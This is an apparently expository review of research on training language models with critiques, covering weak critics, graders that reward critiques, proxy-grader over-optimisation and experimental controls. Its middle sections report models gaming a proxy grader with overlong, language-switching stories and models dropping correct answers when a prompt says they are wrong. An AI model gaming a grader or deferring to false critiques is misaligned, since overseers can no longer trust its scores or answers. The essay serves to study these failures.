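A weak critic is less able to give away the solution. Jin, Li and colleagues tested whether such a critic can still help a stronger model in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026). This matters because people may have to supervise models that can do things people cannot. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA's multiple-choice questions, critiques from a model with 3.8 billion weights raised the accuracy of a model with 14 billion from 50.5% to 52.0%. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey explicit instructions, its score rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On 60 AIME problems, critiques from a model that could solve only 40% of them raised a stronger model's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

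They then reused critiques on different answers. For each question, they took one critique from an earlier exchange and gave it to the strong model with each of its other answers to that question. The "best" critique came, where possible, from an exchange in which a wrong answer became right, and the "worst" from one in which a right answer became wrong. The table shows how often at least one of 4 or 16 final answers was correct.

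| Critique | GPQA, 4 answers | GPQA, 16 answers | IFEval, 4 answers | IFEval, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 83.8% | 72.3% | 77.8% |
| Written for the answer | 77.3% | 90.4% | 84.6% | 90.8% |
| Best, reused | 80.3% | 92.4% | 86.0% | 90.9% |
| Random, reused | 72.2% | 87.4% | 83.0% | 88.5% |
| Worst, reused | 68.2% | 83.3% | 81.6% | 88.0% |

One good critique, reused, did at least as well as separate critiques written for each answer. Jin and colleagues suggest that such critiques point out common errors or overlooked conditions. If so, they are like a teacher's warning to the whole class about an easy mistake in one assignment, and unlike the interchangeable comments that would fit any essay. But Jin and colleagues knew which revisions were correct when they chose the best critiques. A critique that hinted at the correct option would have passed this selection and would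 help with every answer to the question, and they do not report checking for such hints.

A bad critique can be worse than none. The paper reports that on GPQA, the worst critiques led to slightly lower scores than no critique with 16 answers, but its table shows a larger shortfall of 6.6 points with four answers. On IFEval, even the worst critiques beat no critique by about ten points. Much of that gain probably came from having a second try, but the study didn't test revision without a critique.

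Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model on the weak critiques. In the island puzzle, the model would write its wrong answer and the critic would object that A would then be telling the truth. Training goes through the original answer token by token and compares the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the critique c in the prompt. With the critique in view, "That could be true" should look less likely. Training reduces

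Σ KL( π(· | x, earlier tokens) ‖ π(· | x, c, earlier tokens) )

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The model thus learns to predict each token without the critique much as it would have predicted it with the critique.

On IFEval, average accuracy without critiques rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and was still 68.7% at the end of training. On GPQA, a set of science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% in the sixth of ten rounds, then fell to 39.3%, leaving a lasting gain of about one point. The paper's headline figure is the peak, which the researchers selected using the same 121 questions they report as the test. The supervision was also stronger than the title implies, because they kept a critique only if it led to a correct revision, and checking that requires an answer key.

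### Graders that reach the right verdict with a poor critique

Automated tests cannot grade a letter of condolence or a history essay. For such work, developers often use a model that compares two answers, writes a critique and then names the better one. They usually train it by rewarding it when it picks the answer a person preferred.

A grader that chooses between only two verdicts can often be right by luck. Suppose it correctly identifies what separates the answers in half of all pairs and guesses in the rest. It will be right 75% of the time, and a third of its right verdicts will be guesses. These guesses earn the same reward as the other right verdicts, so training also reinforces the critiques that came with them.

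*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a grader compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The grader called both factually correct and chose the first because it was better organised. A human reviewer had also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors, such as blaming the revolution mainly on a weak king. Poor critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of those from a small model trained as a grader. The researchers judged each critique by comparing its main points with those of a human critique, so one that made a different but valid point could count as poor.

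To fix this, they also reward the critique. A wrong verdict scores 0, and a right verdict scores 1, plus a bonus if its critique agrees well enough with the human one. Few collections of human preferences include written critiques, so they train a second model to predict the bonus for examples without one, and they keep training it as the grader changes. When they instead gave no bonus to those examples, the grader did worse than one rewarded for verdicts alone.

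With the bonus, a grader of about seven billion weights improved on all seven tests of agreement with human preferences. Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.8%, against 61.6% without the bonus, but the seven scores in their table average 63.4%, so the gain is closer to two points than three. The critiques changed more noticeably. The grader trained only on verdicts had come to rely on stock praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear", and used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 4,436 for the grader trained with the bonus. The researchers also used each grader to train a policy. Four judge models preferred the answers of the policy trained with the bonus grader 52% of the time and those of the other policy 39% of the time, with the rest ties.

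Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, supervise the critique point by point. One model learns from human critiques to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should make. Another checks whether the grader's critique makes each point correctly, omits it or gets it wrong. If m points match, u are missing and e are wrong, the critique scores

2m ÷ (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that makes three of five points and omits the other two scores 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. If it gets those two wrong instead of omitting them, it scores 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. As in the earlier method, the score adds to the reward only when the verdict is right. When all the grader's attempts at a pair end in the wrong verdict, the system shows it which points its critiques missed, without revealing the right verdict, and lets it try again, so the grader learns partly from feedback on its own critiques.

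Rewarding the critique reduced the share of correct verdicts that came with unreliable critiques from 25.8% to 17.1% and raised the average score on seven preference tests by about two points. Part of the first improvement comes from using the same measure, agreement with human critiques, for both training and evaluation. Training a policy with this grader raised the share of IFEval instruction-following prompts it satisfied from 84.8% to 87.1%, while training with a verdict-only grader lowered it to 83.7%.

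Li and colleagues also reran the earlier method with different base models and less data. With one base model, it scored 66.3% against 65.9% for verdict-only training, and with the other, 67.2% against 67.4%. Rewarding the critique does not reliably make verdicts more accurate, and the details of the supervision seem to matter a lot.

Learning to name faults can also help a grader that gives only a score. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained graders for coding agents. Graders trained only on success or failure could overfit to one agent model. Those that also learned to predict 24 named behaviours, such as insufficient testing, generalised better across models. Graders trained only on benchmark tasks were no better than chance at predicting success in real use.

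### Over-optimisation against a cheap grader

Even a fairly good grader can fail when a model trains against it for long enough. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied tasks where an expert can judge work well but can't judge as much of it as reinforcement learning needs, so a proxy grader has to stand in for the expert most of the time. At first the proxy's score and the expert's usually rise together. Later the proxy's score may keep rising while the expert's falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

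In one set of experiments, Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and wrote a plan for the best first experiment, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each piece and then scored the piece out of 100. In both sets, the proxy started as a copy of the model that did the writing.

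Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, but required on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. Ye and Benton treated these gains as the maximum and measured what share of them each method with fewer expert judgements recovered. Training against the unaided proxy recovered 8% for stories, or about 3 points, and 39% for plans, or about 7. Both figures overstate what the proxy achieves alone, because the expert checked the work at intervals and the researchers kept the version from just before the expert's scores fell.

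The other methods use the expert's critiques to improve the proxy. The model trains against the proxy for a while, the expert criticises a sample of the model's latest output, the researchers update the proxy with those critiques, and training resumes.

| Use of the expert's feedback | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaided proxy) | 8% | 39% |
| Rewrite the writer's instructions, with no training | None | 25% |
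| Add a marking guide to the proxy's prompt | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Add graded examples for each task to the proxy's prompt | About 35% | None |
| Fine-tune the proxy on critiques and scores | About 80% to 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tune the proxy using critiques alone | About 80% | Not reported |

The marking guides needed 30 to 50 times fewer expert judgements than direct training, but for research plans they did no better than the unaided proxy. Fine-tuning worked much better. For stories, it recovered everything with a third of the expert judgements, and about 80% with at most a twentieth. For research plans, it recovered everything with a tenth.

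Ye and Benton also trained a proxy for stories on the expert's scores alone, using as much data as they had for the fine-tuned proxy that recovered the whole gain. The writer over-optimised against it within 200 steps. Each update with new scores made the proxy agree with the expert again, but the writer over-optimised again within another 200 steps. The proxy trained on full critiques resisted over-optimisation much better, even though the researchers updated it only every 800 steps.

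One plausible reason is that a proxy trained only on scores can learn to predict them from any feature that accompanies good stories, and the writer can then produce that feature without writing a good story. But the proxy trained on critiques also wrote out its reasoning before scoring, while the other produced a number directly. Writing out the reasoning may itself have made the critique-trained proxy harder to exploit. Testing a proxy that reasons in writing but learns only from scores would help separate the two explanations.

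Ye and Benton's mathematics shows why a mediocre proxy can help at first. Let A_proxy be a story's advantage over others on the same topic, by the proxy's scores, and let R_expert be the expert's score. If a small training step of size η changes each story's probability in proportion to its advantage, the average expert score changes by about

η × E[R_expert × A_proxy]

This is positive whenever the two graders tend to agree on which stories are better. But it describes only the stories the model writes now, and the graders agreed less as training changed the stories. The formula kept predicting gains while the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suspect that sudden failures, such as incoherent or overlong writing, explain the mismatch. In one run, the expert's scores dropped sharply at step 700, when the stories became extremely long and began to switch languages.

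The expert therefore has to keep critiquing the model's current work. When Ye and Benton restarted the story writer's training from the beginning, proxies trained on critiques of later stories recovered the whole gain, but a proxy trained only on critiques of the untrained model's stories did not. Choosing pieces where the proxy was uncertain or disagreed with the expert produced no better marking guides or examples than choosing at random.

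Ye and Benton used a language model as the expert throughout, and no human judged whether the stories or plans had improved. They ran each method only once or twice, and the maximum is also uncertain. Training too long on the expert's scores made the writing all come out much the same, so they had to choose by hand when to stop.

The method would also take a human expert a lot of time. Fine-tuning the story proxy on a small number of critiques reduced its agreement with the expert, so even the version that used the fewest critiques began with 3,000 and added 1,500 in each round. At Sommers's estimate of 20 to 40 minutes per student paper, the first batch alone would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours.

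## Tests that separate learning from surface compliance

When a model scores higher after training on critiques, the content of the critiques is only one possible cause. The model may also have gained from a second try at each task, from the verdicts that came with the critiques, or from practice at producing what the grader scores highly. No single test separates these causes, but several together can rule out most of them.

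### Unaided work on new tasks

The basic test is to score the model on new tasks, without critique, before and after training. Truscott and Hsu tested students in a similar way in the third week of their experiment, when the students wrote about new pictures without any underlining. This test detects improvement that remains without the critique. It does not show what caused the improvement, and it fails if the tasks are not really new.

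Even random feedback can raise a model's unaided score. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. One suspected reason is that the model had seen the test problems before. It could reconstruct the full text of 54.6% of MATH500 problems from the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that only correct rewards led to consistent improvement on an uncontaminated test.

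Memorised problems may not explain everything. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave a model strings of random tokens and rewarded its responses by coin toss. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with a mathematics instruction. Such training may make an ability the model already has easier to use, and training on critiques could do the same without teaching the model anything new.

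*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows how much a comparison model can change the conclusion. In ordinary on-policy distillation, a small model writes answers and learns from the probabilities that a larger model gives to each token. The new method, CriticOPD, adds a critique when the small model gets a mathematics problem wrong. The larger model lists the errors, and the small model rewrites its solution from the last error onwards. The small model then trains on the rewritten part without the critique in its input.

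A model with 1.7 billion weights averaged 54.7% on six mathematics tests after CriticOPD and 50.1% after ordinary distillation, so the critiques added 4.6 points. On six tests of general knowledge, science and programming, the model scored 60.7% before training, 70.7% after CriticOPD and 70.5% after ordinary distillation on the same mathematics problems. The critiques therefore added almost nothing on these tests, although the 10-point gain alone could suggest that their benefits transferred broadly.

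The researchers chose which version of each model to keep by testing the versions on a separate set of problems. They left the 2022 and 2023 AIME out of that set because 54 of the 60 problems were in the training data.

### The same fault where no comment mentions it

Suppose an essay contains two unsupported claims and the critic points out one. A writer who understands the comment should notice the other claim too. To test this, a researcher can plant two faults of the same kind in a draft and criticise only one.

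A model that knows something is wrong may reread the whole draft, so the draft should also contain an unmentioned fault of a different kind. If the comment points out one unsupported claim and the model repairs a second one more often than the unrelated fault, it has probably learned from the comment what kind of fault to look for. Some faults are easier to spot than others, so the researcher should swap the two kinds in half of the drafts. Adding a few sound passages that resemble the fault would show whether the model applies the comment too widely. Stephan and colleagues included near misses in their training data for the same purpose.

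Sheen's 2009 experiment with errors in using "a" and "the" is the nearest classroom design, but the uncorrected features that improved were different faults from the corrected ones. Lee and colleagues' half-disclosed checklists are a closer match for models, but the hidden items were separate requirements, not repetitions of the same fault.

A test run with the comment still in the prompt measures how widely the model applies the comment, not whether it has learned anything lasting. To test for lasting learning, the researcher can remove the comment after training and count how often the fault appears in new work. That count should be relative to the number of times the fault could have occurred, a comparison missing from Bruton's analysis of one student's past-tense errors.

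### A delayed test after further training

Bitchener and Knoch tested their learners again after ten months because students forget. Time alone does not change a model, so the equivalent is to train it further on other material and then repeat the original test.

Retesting a model after further training can detect whether it has lost what it learned from critiques. The retest alone cannot show why a score fell or held up, since the further training may damage the skill or teach it again. A model that never trained on critiques should therefore go through the same further training as a comparison.

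*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) measures both what a model learns from training and what it retains. When a model trained with its own written feedback on its responses, the best settings matched the largest gain from ordinary fine-tuning with no loss of retention. A retention test like this measures what a model loses during new training, while a delayed test measures whether the new lesson lasts through the next round. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

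### Surface changes and changes in meaning

Faigley and Witte's scheme can show what a critique changed in a revision. A coder who does not know which drafts came with a critique sorts the edits into surface changes and meaning changes. This catches a revision that looks responsive but does not change the meaning. It does not show whether a change in meaning was right, or whether the writer would do better on the next piece. Edit distance takes less work to measure but can only flag near-copies.

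Don-Yehiya and colleagues applied a similar scheme to errors that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only when it received feedback. They had a model classify the main improvement in each revision as content (factuality, completeness or logic) or style (tone, conciseness or formatting). The main improvement was more often in content when the revision was made with feedback than when it was made without. The choice of cases partly explains this result, because only the revisions made with feedback had fixed the error.

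Unaided work has no first draft to compare it with, so a researcher can give the same new prompts to the model before and after training and classify the differences between the two answers. This would show whether training had changed the reasoning or mainly the length and layout. Length deserves particular attention because the small model's answers averaged 10,200 tokens after CriticOPD, compared with 5,300 after ordinary distillation. When the researchers counted every answer over 8,000 tokens as wrong, CriticOPD scored lower than ordinary distillation.

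### Replacing the critique with something else

A researcher can test whether the critique caused a gain by repeating the whole procedure with a substitute for the critique. Classroom experiments use a control group for this, such as the Dutch pupils who revised their texts without feedback. With models, the researcher can be more exact and remove one property of the critique at a time.

With a bare verdict, such as "Your previous answer was incorrect", the model is told that its first answer failed and gets another try, but no explanation. Song and colleagues found that self-distillation worked less well with bare verdicts than with critiques. But even a verdict that carries no information can help. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), GPT-5 mini and o4-mini improved on mathematics tasks when the feedback called every answer incorrect, apparently because they rechecked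 their reasoning. Adding a group that always receives "incorrect" would separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of another try.

Giving a writer a critique of another text directly tests Sommers's complaint that most comments could go on any paper, because the critique has the length, tone and vocabulary of a real one but doesn't fit the work. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) ran this test on revisions in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. Qwen3-8B revised its WritingBench answers, which had an average score of 72.3 out of 100.

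| What the model saw before revising | Change in score |
|---|---|
| No critique | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
| A critique of another answer | +0.55 |
| The critique of its own answer | +2.78 |

About 1.8 of the 2.8 points depended on the model having the right critique. Kim and colleagues then trained the model on revisions of this kind, and its unaided score rose to 76.0. But they used the substitute critiques only for revisions, not for training, so their results do not show how much of the gain from training depended on having the right critique.

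The CriticOPD researchers did train the small model with their substitutes. The table shows the model's average unaided score in mathematics, from one training run per condition.

| Feedback during the rewrite | Unaided score |
|---|---|
| No rewrite (ordinary distillation) | 50.2% |
| The correct answer alone | 48.7% |
| Generic feedback | 53.1% |
| The critique alone | 53.7% |
| The critique and the correct answer | 54.6% |

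Generic feedback produced two-thirds of the full improvement, 2.9 of 4.4 points. The critique alone beat generic feedback by only 0.6 points, and the researchers consider differences below about 0.5 comparable to the variation between training runs. Over three runs, the full feedback beat generic feedback by 1.8 points, but it also contained the correct answer. The full feedback's lead disappeared when the model could write only half as much (50.3% against 50.9%).

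The generic condition probably still contained some critique. The experiment changed only the wording of the feedback, so the critic presumably still determined where the model should start rewriting. Generic feedback would then be similar to underlining an error without explaining it.

A substitute critique should also come from a different question, because Jin and colleagues found that a good critique of one answer can help with other answers to the same question. *Feedback That Backfires* describes a control that replaced a model's failed software call with a different failed call. The two calls shared most of their text, so the control kept much of the effect it was meant to remove.

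A mismatch may not do harm. *Shuffled OPSD* (2026) describes self-distillation in which the teacher model was given an unrelated reference solution and a problem with its words out of order. Models trained this way did better on average than models trained with the matching solution and an intact problem. These were solutions, not critiques, but the result suggests that researchers should test whether the fit caused a gain before crediting it. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found that training on step-by-step critiques of a model's own reasoning beat training on reference solutions by 5.3 points and training on a simple reward by 16.1. They attribute this to the match between the critique and the model's steps. Training on critiques of other answers would test that explanation directly.

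A result near zero also needs careful interpretation. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two models write tests to catch faulty programs. Over three rounds, the models received reports on which faulty programs each test had caught. Placebo reports had the same format and number of catches, but assigned the catches to tests at random. On a set of 138 tasks, real reports outperformed placebo reports by 2.0 points with one model and 0.3 with the other.

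Liang and colleagues decided in advance that differences of up to two points would not matter in practice. Neither result was precise enough to show whether the true difference exceeded that limit, so they call the value of the detailed feedback unresolved. The study did not update any model's weights, but setting a limit in advance would work equally well in training experiments.

A false critique tests whether a model evaluates a comment or just follows it. Sommers's cases of teachers who misread a draft come close to this test, though no teacher would write false comments on purpose. The chemistry model in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers when told they were wrong, but corrected only about 6% of its wrong answers when given the same message.

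Some of those changes might have happened without the message, since a model's answers vary between attempts. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) shows how much this can matter. When a prompt attributed a wrong answer to a source such as an expert or a student, GPT-5.4 gave that answer 21.4% of the time overall and 10.1% of the time on questions it had answered correctly without the cue. A model that ignored every comment would get a perfect score on such a test, so the test should include true critiques as well. A researcher can also train one copy of a model on true critiques and another on false ones. If their unaided scores rise equally, the improvement did not depend on the critiques being true.

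### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher trains three copies of a model, one on real critiques, one on critiques shuffled among the texts, and one on verdicts alone. Each copy's score is the percentage of new tasks it solves.

| Measurement | Score |
|---|---|
| Before training, unaided | 40 |
| Before training, with a critique in the prompt | 70 |
| After training on real critiques, unaided | 61 |
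| After training on shuffled critiques, unaided | 55 |
| After training on bare verdicts, unaided | 52 |
| On a different kind of task, before training, unaided | 42 |
| On a different kind of task, after training on real critiques, unaided | 47 |

Before training, a critique in the prompt was worth 70 − 40 = 30 points. Training on real critiques raised the unaided score by 61 − 40 = 21 points. The share of the aided gain that the model retained is

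21 ÷ 30 = 0.70

The researcher can say that the model now achieves, without help, 70% of the gain that once required a critique. But the researcher can't credit the critiques with all of that, because the same calculation for bare verdicts gives 12 ÷ 30, or 40%.

The comparison with shuffled critiques gives the part that depends on the critique fitting the text:

61 − 55 = 6 of the 21 points, or 29%

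This supports the claim that matching each critique to its text added six points for this model and training method. The other 15 points are also real improvement, but the developer could have gotten 12 of them from bare verdicts. The remaining three might come from general advice in the shuffled critiques or from the longer text.

The six-point difference is more trustworthy on a larger test. With 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about five points, so chance could easily explain the result. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error is about 2.2 points, and the difference would be fairly convincing if it also appeared across several training runs.

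The gain on the different kind of task is 5 points, about a quarter of the gain on the familiar kind, so the training did no harm there and something may have carried over. The result doesn't show that the critiques were responsible, because the researcher did not give those tasks to the other two copies. In the CriticOPD experiment, nearly all of the apparent transfer disappeared under that comparison.

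### Graders that overlook a correct repair

All these scores depend on a grader that can recognise an improvement, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a strong model often could not. Their planted errors were in answers that OpenAI's o3 gave to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming and mathematics. Gemini 3 Flash made four faulty versions of each answer by reversing a cause and its effect, omitting an essential detail, swapping one name or number for another, or inverting a logical condition. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts becomes a command to delete every account.

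For each error, Gemini 3 Flash also wrote short complaints in the style of a hurried user. The researchers took 1,000 complaints from real conversations, leaving out matters of taste and choosing ones that seemed to apply to anyone asking the same question. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked each repair against the complaint.

The same model also chose the better of the revisions made with and without feedback, this time without seeing the complaint. The last two columns of the table cover the cases in which only the revision made with feedback repaired the fault.

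| Errors | Reviser | Repaired without feedback | Repaired with feedback | Decisive cases | Judge chose the repaired answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 205 | 54.6% |
| Planted | Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 574 | 80.9% |
| Real | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 215 | 34.0% |
| Real | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 274 | 54.0% |

(The paper is inconsistent about Qwen3-8B's repairs of planted errors. Its tables give the figures above, while its text gives 42.7% and 77.9%.)

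These repair rates for planted errors came from complaints that included an explanation of how to fix the answer. Complaints that only marked the answer as wrong still produced about a third of the gain (3 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 10 for Qwen3-8B).

Feedback raised the repair rate in all four settings. But across all revisions of real answers, not just the decisive ones, the judge preferred those made without feedback by 55% to 33% for Gemini 3 Flash and 52% to 35% for Qwen3-8B. A researcher who relied on this judge would have concluded that user feedback made the answers worse.

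Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that models are poor judges of faults they cannot repair by themselves. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen3-8B's revisions in which only one had fixed the planted error. Gemini chose the right revision 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without feedback, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. If the grader and the writer struggle with the same errors, the grader will tend to miss the repairs for which the writer most needed a critique. An evaluation would then underestimate how much the critique helped, and training against such a grader would fail to reward that help.

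The drop from 87.7% to 72.2% fits this explanation but does not prove it, because some errors may be hard for any judge to detect. A judge from another developer, with different weaknesses, would help tell the two possibilities apart. Gemini 3 Flash had also planted the errors that it later repaired and judged.

Revisions differ in many ways at once, which probably distracts the judge and accounts for much of the problem. When the judge compared each original answer with its faulty version, with almost nothing else changed, it preferred the original in 97% to 99% of pairs. It was wrong or undecided in fewer than 50 of these pairs in total, but it misjudged 93 of Gemini 3 Flash's 205 decisive cases, so it must have been able to detect many of those errors when little else differed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judge favours improvements in style. The failure did not occur with every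 reviser. In early results with a third, GPT-OSS-20B, the judge chose the repaired answer in 95% of decisive cases.

The figures for real complaints are less certain because they depend on the automatic check of what counts as a repair. Human annotators labelled samples of the revisions, and the paper reports their agreement, apparently with the automatic check, as Cohen's kappa. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance:

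κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 between the annotators and the check for 94 planted errors, but only 0.24 for 63 real complaints. If each had called 80% of revisions repaired, they would have agreed 68% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed about 76% of the time.

Agreement was so weak that some of the cases counted as decisive probably were not, and the judge may have been right to prefer the answer that the check called unrepaired. Real users also often complain without giving the correct answer, which gives the check little information to use. The annotators found it too hard to compare whole answers, so there is no human assessment of the judge's preferences. The 54.6% for planted errors is therefore better evidence of a faulty judge than the 34% for real ones.

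Graders can also exaggerate progress. When Liang and colleagues used a single accepted program as the standard for correct output, one method's apparent gain was 9 to 15 points larger than with a panel of accepted programs. Agreement between two models only partly guards against this, because both may miss the same things. Kim and colleagues found that model judges from two developers picked the same best critique for 89.5% of prompts, but their blind comparison by three human readers is stronger evidence. The majority preferred the trained model's answer for 42 of 50 prompts and the original model's for 3, with 5 ties.

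### A minimum set of measurements

Anyone who claims that critique taught a model something should report at least the following:

- The model's unaided score before and after training, on tasks that are not in its training data, and the variation between training runs.
- Its score before training with a critique in the prompt, which is needed to calculate the share of the aided gain retained.
- The unaided scores of copies trained in the same way on bare verdicts and on critiques of other texts, with the same number of attempts.
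- The scores of all these copies on a different kind of task.
- How often the criticised fault appears in new work, relative to the chances to commit it, according to a test or a human reader who looks for that particular fault.

Researchers who claim that the lesson lasts also need to test the model after further training. Showing that the model can judge criticism, and not just follow it, requires testing it with both true and false critiques.
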